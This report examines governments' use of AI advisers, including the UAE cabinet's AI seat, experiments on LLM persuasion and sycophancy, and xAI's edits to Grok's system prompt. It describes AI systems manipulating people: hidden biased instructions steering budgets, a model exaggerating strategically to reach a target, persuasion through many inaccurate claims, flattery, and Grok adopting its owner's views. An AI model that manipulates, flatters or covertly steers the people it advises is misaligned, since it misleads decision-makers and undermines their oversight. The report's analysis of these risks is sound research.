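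Redbox was never fully independent of American companies. It was a layer of software, built with help from the consulting firm Accenture, on top of language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the government controlled that layer, including the standing instructions and the choice of model. A department that replaces such a tool with a company's finished product gives up some of that control. Switzerland went further toward independence than Britain with GovGPT, which uses an openly available model from Meta. A government can keep running its copy of such a model even if the developer changes or withdraws later versions, although the copy may fall behind the best commercial systems.

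Free and cheap offers make it harder to justify the expense of an in-house tool. OpenAI offered US federal agencies a year of its business version of ChatGPT for $1. Kendal predicts in The Washington Times that the federal government will come to depend on such tools and find them too powerful to remove. A low introductory price is consistent with that prediction, since the supplier can raise it once staff have built their work around the product, but also with ordinary competition, in which several companies accept losses to win a large customer.

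So far there is little sign that any of these governments depends on a particular chatbot. Redbox's users sent about five messages each per week, and the British government replaced the tool within months. Sweden cut off the web versions of two leading chatbots for the prime minister's office and the ministries in a single day. According to Mediafax, the European Parliament went further in February 2026 and switched off AI functions on all its work devices, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Its staff could presumably still write summaries themselves, unlike the staff of a ministry that had let its analysts go.

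## The United Arab Emirates' cabinet: an AI with an official seat

Kristersson and Lee consulted chatbots informally and could have stopped at any time, whereas the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made an AI system an official part of its cabinet. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that the National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the Council of Ministers from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and state companies. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade* lists the system's tasks as supporting decisions, analysing them in real time, giving technical advice and making policies more efficient in every sector.

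The UAE is a federation of seven monarchies. The rulers choose a president from among themselves, the president appoints the prime minister, and voters can't remove either of them. The AI adviser serves only this state, but its reach there is very wide. If it overestimated how much electricity the country will need in 2035, the energy ministry, a state utility and a state-owned builder of solar plants could all plan around the same wrong figure. Each would then see the others' plans as confirmation.

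Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system in the present tense as a member of these boards. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the system has advised the federal boards since January 2026. Neither source gives an example of the system's advice.

### Thirty-two advisers

On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved a second system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, which consists of 32 specialised AI advisers. The government has not explained how it relates to the first system, so it may be a new version of it. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, the advisers estimate the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal before the cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with the UAE's national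 priorities, and make recommendations. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system connects new topics to earlier cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each subject. Once the cabinet has decided, the system monitors how ministries carry out the decision.

A cabinet has good reasons to want such help. At the same September meeting, ministers approved the negotiation and signing of 70 international agreements, on subjects from customs to energy. No minister can read 70 agreements closely in one sitting, so a system that spots a conflict between two of them would be useful. In *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, the AI strategist Yaser Alshehhi points out that a transport policy also affects the economy, infrastructure and the environment. He belongs to a national programme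 for experts and has little reason to criticise the government, but his point is sound. However, ministers who have no time to read the agreements also have no time to check the system's output about them.

The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources". This should keep out invented studies, which chatbots sometimes cite. It also lets whoever approves the sources change the advice without altering the software, for example by leaving out studies that find a high social cost of carbon.

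National priorities such as oil revenue and lower emissions can conflict, so the comparison with them depends on how much weight each one gets, as in the invented carbon-tax case. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* points out that there is no established science for choosing what goal to optimise for.

The 32 advisers may all run on the same model. If all 32 estimated the same quantity and their errors correlated at 0.5, they would provide less information than two independent advisers. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that people who think differently can together outperform an individual expert. Thirty-two similar programs would not have this advantage.

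The link to earlier decisions helps a cabinet stay consistent. But over the years, more and more of those decisions will have followed the system's own recommendations. The system would then present its past advice as precedent, and the cabinet could treat an early mistake as established policy.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders cannot tell whether the system has changed any decision. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed one of the bodies it advises the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence & Development reviews national programmes* (2026) reports that the council discussed energy, the environment and the tax system on 9 November. WAM's *Chaired by Mansour bin Zayed, Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development* (2026) reports that it discussed trade, energy and cybersecurity on 27 November.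 Neither report mentions any advice from an AI. This is only weak evidence that the advice was unimportant, because such reports list topics and rarely describe what anyone argued.

The September announcement does not name the company or agency that built the Cabinet AI Advisor. tbreak (2026), a technology site, reports that it is a different product from the government agents developed by Microsoft and the firm Inception42. In November the cabinet approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run AI systems. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports on the partners that have joined it, but joining FedAI does not mean that a partner built the cabinet's adviser. Without knowing who built the adviser and who approves its sources, we cannot say who can change its advice.

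The one published figure on performance is doubtful. In April 2025 the cabinet set up an office for "regulatory intelligence", which uses AI to help draft laws and connects federal and local laws with court rulings. When the prime minister announced the advisory seats two months later, Middle East AI News reported that this system had already sped up lawmaking by 70%. But its article on the renamed council said the project's purpose was to speed up lawmaking by "up to 70 percent". The outlet uses AI to help write its articles, and it may have mistaken a target for a result. Even if lawmaking did get faster, that would not show that the laws were better.

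The UAE announcement lists confidentiality among the adviser's core principles. Democratic cabinets also deliberate in secret, and Britain normally releases its cabinet papers only after 20 years. But British ministries publish estimates of the costs and benefits of many proposed laws, so outside economists can challenge the figures while parliament is still debating. The UAE could likewise keep ministers' discussions confidential and publish the system's estimates. Sultan AlRaeesi, another of the experts WAM interviewed, wants clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability as AI moves closer to policymaking.

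### Ministers assessed on their use of AI

The cabinet seat is part of a much larger programme. In April 2026 the government set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations within two years to agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions by itself. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mohammed called AI the government's future "executive partner" and said the government would assess ministers on their ability to adopt the change, their speed and their mastery of AI tools.

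A minister who doubts the system's recommendation to cut a fuel subsidy, for example, has every right to reject it, but he knows that the prime minister is grading him on how well he adopts AI. The assessment covers the use of AI in ministries, not agreement with the cabinet's adviser, so rejecting the recommendation might not hurt his grade. He may still follow it to avoid the risk. If ministers follow advice for this reason, a high rate of acceptance is weak evidence that the advice is good, and part of the influence belongs to the prime minister.

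The people who promote AI in the UAE's government also supervise it. The renamed council, under Deputy Prime Minister Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, reviews policies and laws from federal bodies and advises the cabinet on them. It also supervises plans to expand the use of AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. Within each ministry, the minister heads the team that introduces agentic AI, and the team sets its own targets and the indicators for judging them, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

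In June 2026 the cabinet merged three bodies into an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, under Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* says it will lead the national AI strategy and run data platforms that support government decisions, and also set standards and make sure federal bodies comply. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* describes this as a dual mandate to speed up adoption and to govern it. The safeguards listed in the article include model audits, bias tests and a procedure for referring high-impact decisions to someone more senior.

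One authority can do both jobs, and it may understand the technology better than a separate regulator would. But it will be tempted to go easy on a system it has promised will succeed. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it had neglected safety.

The strategy that the cabinet approved on 25 November 2026 makes careful checking harder still. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), it aims to cut the time for government operations and strategy development by at least half, and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's work by 90%. The 90% target means little without a baseline. If 10% of a ministry's reports now contain errors, a 90% improvement could mean reducing this to 1%, but the ministry could count differently.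 Time is much easier to measure, so a ministry under pressure will probably meet the speed target first, and it could do so by skipping the second opinion.

The same strategy could reduce dependence on suppliers. The government plans to run at least 90% of its agentic AI on secure government infrastructure, where a foreign company would find it harder to change a model suddenly. It also plans to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits. Whether this keeps the government competent depends on what they learn, since an official who can operate an AI tool may not be able to estimate the effects of a subsidy without it.

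FedAI gives all federal bodies a single point of access to AI. This makes it easier to detect misuse and perhaps to replace a bad model everywhere at once. It could also let whoever runs the access point change what every ministry receives.

### Where advice turns into decisions

In 2025, Albania went further than the UAE, at least in name, by giving an AI called Diella a minister's title and responsibility for public procurement. This led to a legal challenge. The title raises the question of who is responsible if a contract goes to the wrong company. The UAE avoids this question by calling its system an adviser, so ministers remain responsible for each decision. But this also makes the system harder to challenge. A company that loses a contract knows it has lost and may be able to sue, but nobody can easily sue over a recommendation that led a cabinet to change its energy policy.

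In September the UAE's cabinet also approved a system for issuing cabinet decisions, which agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor will support. The stated aims are continuity and speed. The system may only draft documents and send them to offices, or it could also let decisions go through between meetings with very little discussion. The announcement describes a "governed framework" but does not specify which steps a person must approve.

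Rost cites Han, who classifies AI governance by whether the process is democratic and whether the result is binding. Han considers binding rule without a democratic process the most serious case. The UAE's adviser is undemocratic, but its advice is not binding, so it falls just outside this category. Agents that carry out government operations by themselves may belong in it. If an agent refuses a family's application for housing support, the refusal binds the family, even if ministers can ignore the AI in cabinet.

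These systems could also judge their own work. Mohammed Alketbi, a third expert in WAM's report, expects AI to support the whole process from analysis and action to monitoring and adaptation, without replacing ministers' judgement or accountability. Sheikh Mohammed expects it to "even evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". Suppose the adviser recommends a subsidy for home insulation, agents pay it out, and the adviser then reports that it saved energy. If the forecast wrongly assumed that insulated homes use 30% less electricity, and the adviser calculates the savings from that assumption instead of from meter readings, its report will match the forecast whatever the homes actually saved. The IMF's economists found their mistake by comparing forecasts with growth figures that did not depend on those forecasts.

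### Does expertise give a right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. An accountant may know better than her client how he should spend his salary, but that doesn't entitle her to spend it for him. As Rost explains, even an agent that demonstrably produced better policies would not have shown that it had the right to govern.

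Estlund's objection allows a government to consult the best expert it can find, and a purely advisory seat for an AI involves no claim to rule. The objection applies once ministers follow the system because they can no longer judge its recommendations. In the UAE, however, it applies first to the rulers. Sheikh Mohammed told the September meeting that the country had built trust through its systems, policies and infrastructure. On Estlund's view, good results of this kind do not give a government the right to rule, whether they come from a ruler's judgement or an AI's.

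John Danaher warns of a "threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm, in which citizens cannot take part in decisions because they cannot follow them. Two older ideas, which Rost distinguishes, help make this concern more precise. John Rawls thought that a government must justify its use of power with reasons that all citizens can understand. Jürgen Habermas thought that legitimate laws must come from debate among free and equal citizens. A clear explanation of the adviser's reasoning might meet Rawls's requirement but not Habermas's, because citizens can understand a conclusion that did not come from their debate.

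Danaher's worry adds little in the UAE, where people could not take part in cabinet decisions even before the AI had a seat. Making the system easier to understand would not give them a vote. The worry matters more for a democracy that copies the idea, because parliaments in democracies can question ministers about their reasons and judge the answers.

Henrik Skaug Sætra defends a limited technocracy of AI, in which the system works out policies while people keep control of society's goals. The UAE's arrangement looks similar because its system judges proposals by national priorities that people have set. But those people are the rulers, so the defence supports the UAE's arrangement only for someone who already accepts the rulers' right to choose the goals. Goals are also hard to separate from methods, since a technical setting such as the discount rate can involve a value judgement.

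The philosopher Joseph Raz offers an easier test. He holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People must be able to judge its record, but they need not understand its reasoning. Rost doubts that people could judge the record of a system far more capable than they are. With today's systems this seems feasible for many questions, though it takes more than counting results. The UAE's cabinet reported that public charging stations for electric cars increased from 360 in 2021 to 1,200 in 2025. Anyone could check that increase, but finding out how many of the 840 new stations the government's policy had caused would also require an estimate of how many stations companies would have built without it.

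A useful record would therefore contain the system's forecasts of what would happen with and without each policy, along with the eventual result. The government could give these to an independent auditor even if it kept the recommendations secret. After a few years, ministers would know which subjects they could trust the system on.

### Accountability for advice

Following Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, Rost divides accountability into three conditions: outsiders can see what an institution does and why, a suitable body can demand that it justify its decisions, and someone can impose consequences if it performs badly. An adviser need not meet all three itself. Voters cannot dismiss a prime minister's economists, for example, but they can dismiss the prime minister.

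For AI advice, this means the minister must be able to defend the decision without referring to the system. If he raises a fuel tax on its recommendation, he should be able to explain how much households will pay, why he accepts that cost and which alternatives he rejected. Parliament needs enough of the underlying estimates to check his explanation. A minister who can't defend the decision this way has deferred to the system rather than used it as an adviser, however good its advice was, and voters who remove him may get a successor who follows the same system.

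With or without AI, ministers in the UAE are accountable to the rulers, who can dismiss them, but have very little accountability to the people who live under their policies. Citizens who belong to an electoral college vote for half the members of the Federal National Council, which discusses laws but cannot remove the government.

An AI adviser could still change how such a state works. Rulers depend on human officials, who can object, delay, leak or resign. A ruler who can get competent advice and administration without them has less need to listen to them. Political theorists in the republican tradition would worry about this even under a benevolent ruler. Rost cites Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, whether or not he uses it. A better adviser might make a ruler's interference wiser but would not give anyone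 more control over him.

Officials in autocracies often hide bad news because they fear for their careers. The system could also help correct this, since an AI has no career to lose and might report that a ruler's favourite project is failing. But the officials who choose its approved sources could leave out bad news, and the system could be sycophantic, like the chatbot in AlgorithmWatch's test. A ruler could test for sycophancy by asking the system to assess a project he knows has failed, with and without calling it his favourite, and comparing the answers.

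## Persuasion experiments: how far AI advice moves people

Outsiders cannot see whether the UAE's ministers follow their AI adviser, but researchers can measure how far volunteers follow one. They ask people for an answer, give them advice or let them talk to an AI, and then ask again. When the answer is a number, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

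Suppose an official expects a carbon tax to cost the average household $100 a year. An AI estimates $150, and the official revises her estimate to $130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.6. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

People sometimes change an answer just by thinking about it again, and the weight-of-advice measure counts this change as the adviser's influence. Dahl's measure of power avoids the problem by subtracting what would have happened anyway. Researchers can approximate this by giving different advice to similar people and comparing their decisions.

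In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, then showed them a portfolio recommended by an AI and let them revise their own. Half saw a portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo with 50% in two risky products, and the rest saw one from GPT-4o with 40% in the two safest. Both models had worked from the same table of returns and risks. The employees' cash bonus depended on how their chosen portfolio did in a simulation.

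The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the recommendations. About 81% of the employees changed their portfolios, and those who did typically moved about halfway to the AI's recommendation. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. The researchers had not told either model to favour risk or safety, yet which model advised people affected how much risk they took.

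### How much weight is too much

Following advice closely is sensible if the adviser is better informed. Suppose an official and an AI both estimate next year's growth, and their errors are independent and scatter around the truth. The most accurate combination then gives the AI's estimate a weight of

variance of the official's error / (variance of the official's error + variance of the AI's error).

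If the official's error has a standard deviation of 2 points and the AI's has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. An official who moved only halfway toward that estimate would be giving it too little weight.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than the evidence justifies, for example by following it despite clear warnings from other sources. Researchers cannot detect this bias from the weight of advice unless they also know how accurate the adviser is. Research on advice from other people has mostly found that people make the opposite mistake and stay too close to their own first judgement.

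Moving only part of the way gives little protection against an adviser that expects it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model an adviser that wants to bring a decision to a particular target. If it knows the weight its advice will get, its best recommendation is

advice = first estimate + (target − first estimate) / weight.

Suppose a minister plans a carbon tax of $20 and gives advice a weight of 0.5, meaning he moves halfway toward the recommended figure. An adviser with a target of $50 would recommend $80, and the minister would settle on $50, believing he had compromised. This works only if he does not notice the exaggeration. If he found $80 absurd, he might ignore the advice altogether.

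Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an experiment, the City Manager Game, in which 69 people on a university course forecast things such as the number of applications for a city grant. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand and presented it as coming from the city's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. When people saw only one source, the weights they gave its advice were 0.65 for the city's AI and 0.55 for each of the others. These figures count rounds more heavily when the gap between forecast and advice was large. Averaging the weights person by person gave 0.38 for the city's AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. This reverses the order, so small differences between published weights mean little.

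When both AIs gave advice, people put a weight of 0.35 on their own forecast, 0.37 on the city's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. Suppose someone first expects 400 applications, the city's AI says 500 and the personal AI says 300. The final forecast is

0.35 × 400 + 0.37 × 500 + 0.28 × 300 = 409.

With the city's AI alone, at a weight of 0.65, the figure would have been 465, the same as if both AIs had given 500. A second adviser therefore limits the influence of the first only when the two disagree, and LLMs often make the same mistakes.

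People may also not bother to get a second opinion. In ten rounds of the game, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and ten seconds to type it, but in only 20% with a ten-character code and eight seconds. Many tried and failed, but 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the advice. Getting a second opinion on a carbon tax takes a ministry much more effort than typing a code.

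### An AI told to persuade

Many policy questions have no numerical answer, so persuasion researchers ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 LLMs about one or more of 707 political issues. The researchers told each LLM which position to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

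When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the LLMs moved people by 8.3 points. Telling them to provide facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, and worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Giving the LLMs information about the person they were talking to, the kind of targeting many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

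Special training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and then always sent the reply it picked. This raised the effect of a small, openly available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive adviser too.

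The more persuasive methods usually made the LLMs less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims made with it were inaccurate. The false claims were probably not what persuaded people, since telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. They may be a by-product of making so many claims.

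Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best performers. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

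| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, in the experiments with debaters | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. People were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they felt the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they were told was inaccurate.

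The AI also led people to give more of their own money to charity. Participants talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

### A hidden bias in a budget

An AI adviser whose advice leans in one direction could also influence a decision without being told to persuade anyone. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with a chatbot and then made a final decision. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and for some people hidden instructions gave it a liberal or conservative bias. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, for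 people whose chatbot had the opposite political leaning to their own.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

In a $100 million budget, the Democrats would have moved about $8.4 million out of education and welfare. The changes to education were clearly different from those that people made with a neutral chatbot, but some of the smaller changes were not.

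People who recognised that the chatbot was biased were influenced about as much as those who did not. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected. The researchers did not assign knowledge or awareness at random, so neither finding shows how much a warning or a training course would help. The mayors' city was also imaginary, so no voters could punish them for closing a school.

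### An AI asked for advice

A government would normally ask an AI for help with a decision, not tell it to argue for one side. The danger is that a sycophantic AI will confirm what the user already thinks, as in AlgorithmWatch's test with two German politicians. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this drives people further apart. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. One was how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Others concerned savings, taxes and sharing money with a stranger, often with real payments.

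Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after a short chat with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The chatbots were sycophantic, and 62% of the points they raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, the chats brought people with opposite leanings closer together. The gap between the two sides' choices was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chat and about 0.81 after one, a fifth smaller. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

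The likely reason is that even a flattering chatbot mentions some arguments the user has overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbots more sycophantic, so that 77% of their points supported the user, the benefit of the advice disappeared and the two sides were about as far apart as without a chat.

This is good news about sycophancy, but the chats still influenced people's choices, moving them towards each other. Errors became smaller on questions with a correct answer, but nobody can say whether choices improved on questions of value. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people became more confident in their decisions, but the more sycophantic chatbots raised confidence even further while reducing errors less. If many governments used one adviser, the same process could make their policies more alike, even where they have good reasons to differ.

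In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that AI advice had no clear effect on how much people gave to charity. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. But they gave £25.80 on average after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

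The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Calculated from the published figures, the effect of AI advice lies between a fall of about £10 and a rise of about £1. Still, the experiment shows that people can admire an adviser without changing what they do. A survey in which ministers praise their AI system would therefore be poor evidence that it influences them.

The AI's suggestions help explain the result. When it named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the person it was advising. A government that tests an AI adviser by asking directly for its views may therefore learn little about what the AI will recommend to a minister.

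### Why the results differ

The two experiments on giving show how much an AI's influence depends on its instructions. An AI told to raise money for Save the Children had three times the effect of professional canvassers, while an AI asked for help with a decision had no clear effect. The experiments also used different charities, models and sums of money, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. But an adviser that mostly reflects the user's own view does not push people in any particular direction. In the pension experiment, the two recommendations differed greatly, and so did the choices people made after seeing them.

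The pension and Save the Children experiments suggest that AI can sway people's decisions about money as well as the opinions they give in surveys. However, the stakes were small in both. Someone who gives away 20 pence after a pleasant conversation might not give away a month's salary, and none of the experiments described here put a career or an election at risk.

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on giving had also disappeared when people got a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

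The fading of AI's persuasive effects protects a government less than it protects a voter. If an AI persuades a finance minister to back a tax in the week the budget closes, the tax becomes law even if the minister changes back by the following year. A minister may also spend hours every week with a chatbot, as Germany's digital minister says he does, while conversations with the AI that competed against debaters typically lasted 14 minutes.

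Using an AI adviser for a long time could make people rely on it more, or it could teach them when to distrust it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, chats brought people's views closer together among those who used AI at least weekly than among others. But the weekly users had chosen to use AI often and may have differed from the others in other ways. Forecasters in the City Manager Game soon learned the correct answers and could adjust their trust, but ministers seldom get such quick feedback.

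### From volunteers to ministers

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports three experiments on automation bias in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. The experiments found no evidence that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. The civil servants may have been unusually careful because they took part soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system. They also received a simple prediction and did not talk with a chatbot that could answer their objections.

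*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compares the reasoning of LLMs with the official explanations attached to Romanian bills. The comparison tests the quality of the advice but not whether legislators would follow it. The study notes that legislators have little time for a growing number of proposals, which is a reason to expect them to rely on such advice.

A minister with staff should be harder to persuade than a volunteer in an experiment. Much of the AI's persuasive power in the experiments came from making dozens of claims faster than anyone could check them, but a ministry can check them the next morning. Ministers also often read advice instead of discussing it, and in the 2025 study a conversation with an LLM was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. Knowledge of the issue gives only some protection. The AI's lead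 over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. These protections weaken if the staff use the same AI to check the claims, or if the ministry's experts have left.

Unlike volunteers in experiments, ministers answer to parties and voters, which gives them a reason to resist advice. A minister who has campaigned against a carbon tax would suffer serious political damage by changing sides after a chat. The same minister and party may have no public position on the discount rate. AI advice would therefore probably influence technical settings more than well-known promises, but a technical setting can still decide whether a climate rule passes its cost-benefit test.

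People in the persuasion experiments heard from only one side, but a finance minister hears from an environment minister, an opposition and industry groups, all of whom may have their own AI. Their arguments could partly cancel out, as the conflicting forecasts did in the City Manager Game. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if all the rivals use the same few systems, influence could pass to the companies that supply them, because those companies can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for.

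## Grok: an owner who can change what the adviser says

In 2025 the public could watch Elon Musk's company xAI repeatedly change the political answers of Grok, its popular chatbot, which answers questions on his social network X. Like most chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt before every conversation, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes and users normally do not see. An operator can use these instructions to set a polite tone, but also to steer advice. For example, an instruction to mention job losses first whenever someone asks about carbon taxes could slant every answer on the subject without containing anything false.

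### Five months of changes

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt was stopping it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the block was brief and that xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI.

Somebody changed the prompt again in May, and for several hours on the 14th Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics, Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Users noticed at once because the replies had nothing to do with their questions.

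xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not say who had made the change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The company promised extra checks on changes to the prompt and constant monitoring of the answers. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where anyone could read and comment on them.

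Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. By 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), and stopped Grok's replies on X that evening.

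xAI later gave a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports the company's explanation that a software update late on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. If so, reading the prompt on GitHub would probably not have been enough to find the problem, because the software was adding instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. xAI apologised, removed the old code and published the new prompt.

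A new version, Grok 4, came out on 9 July. Users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion on a controversial subject before giving its own. In one answer about Israel and the Palestinians, 54 of the 64 citations were about Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes in *Grok* how he got a similar result on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported and told it to answer in one word. It searched X for Musk's posts and answered "Israel". For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok compared both sides' arguments at length despite the one-word limit.

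The system prompt did not mention Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that the model had inferred whose company built it and searched for a view to adopt, and that nobody had intended this. On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It added and published an instruction for Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

These searches are the most worrying incident for a government that wants advice. By Dahl's measure, Musk influenced the answers because different posts by him could have changed them, even though he may have done nothing to cause this. Firing a rogue employee would not have helped. Users found the problem only because Grok displayed its searches and a record of its reasoning. An official who received just the final answer could not have known where it came from.

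### What the prompt could change

The New York Times tested how much xAI's edits changed Grok's answers by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises the results. Some of the edits followed complaints from Musk. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. He also disliked its answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation and promised to "fix that by morning", according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

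| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Impossible to say "without neutral statistics" | The left has been associated with more incidents |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | Misinformation and disinformation | Low fertility rates |
| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" | Two |

By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the 41 answers to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The prompt was therefore an imprecise tool, but it worked best on the subjects a policy adviser would mostly deal with.

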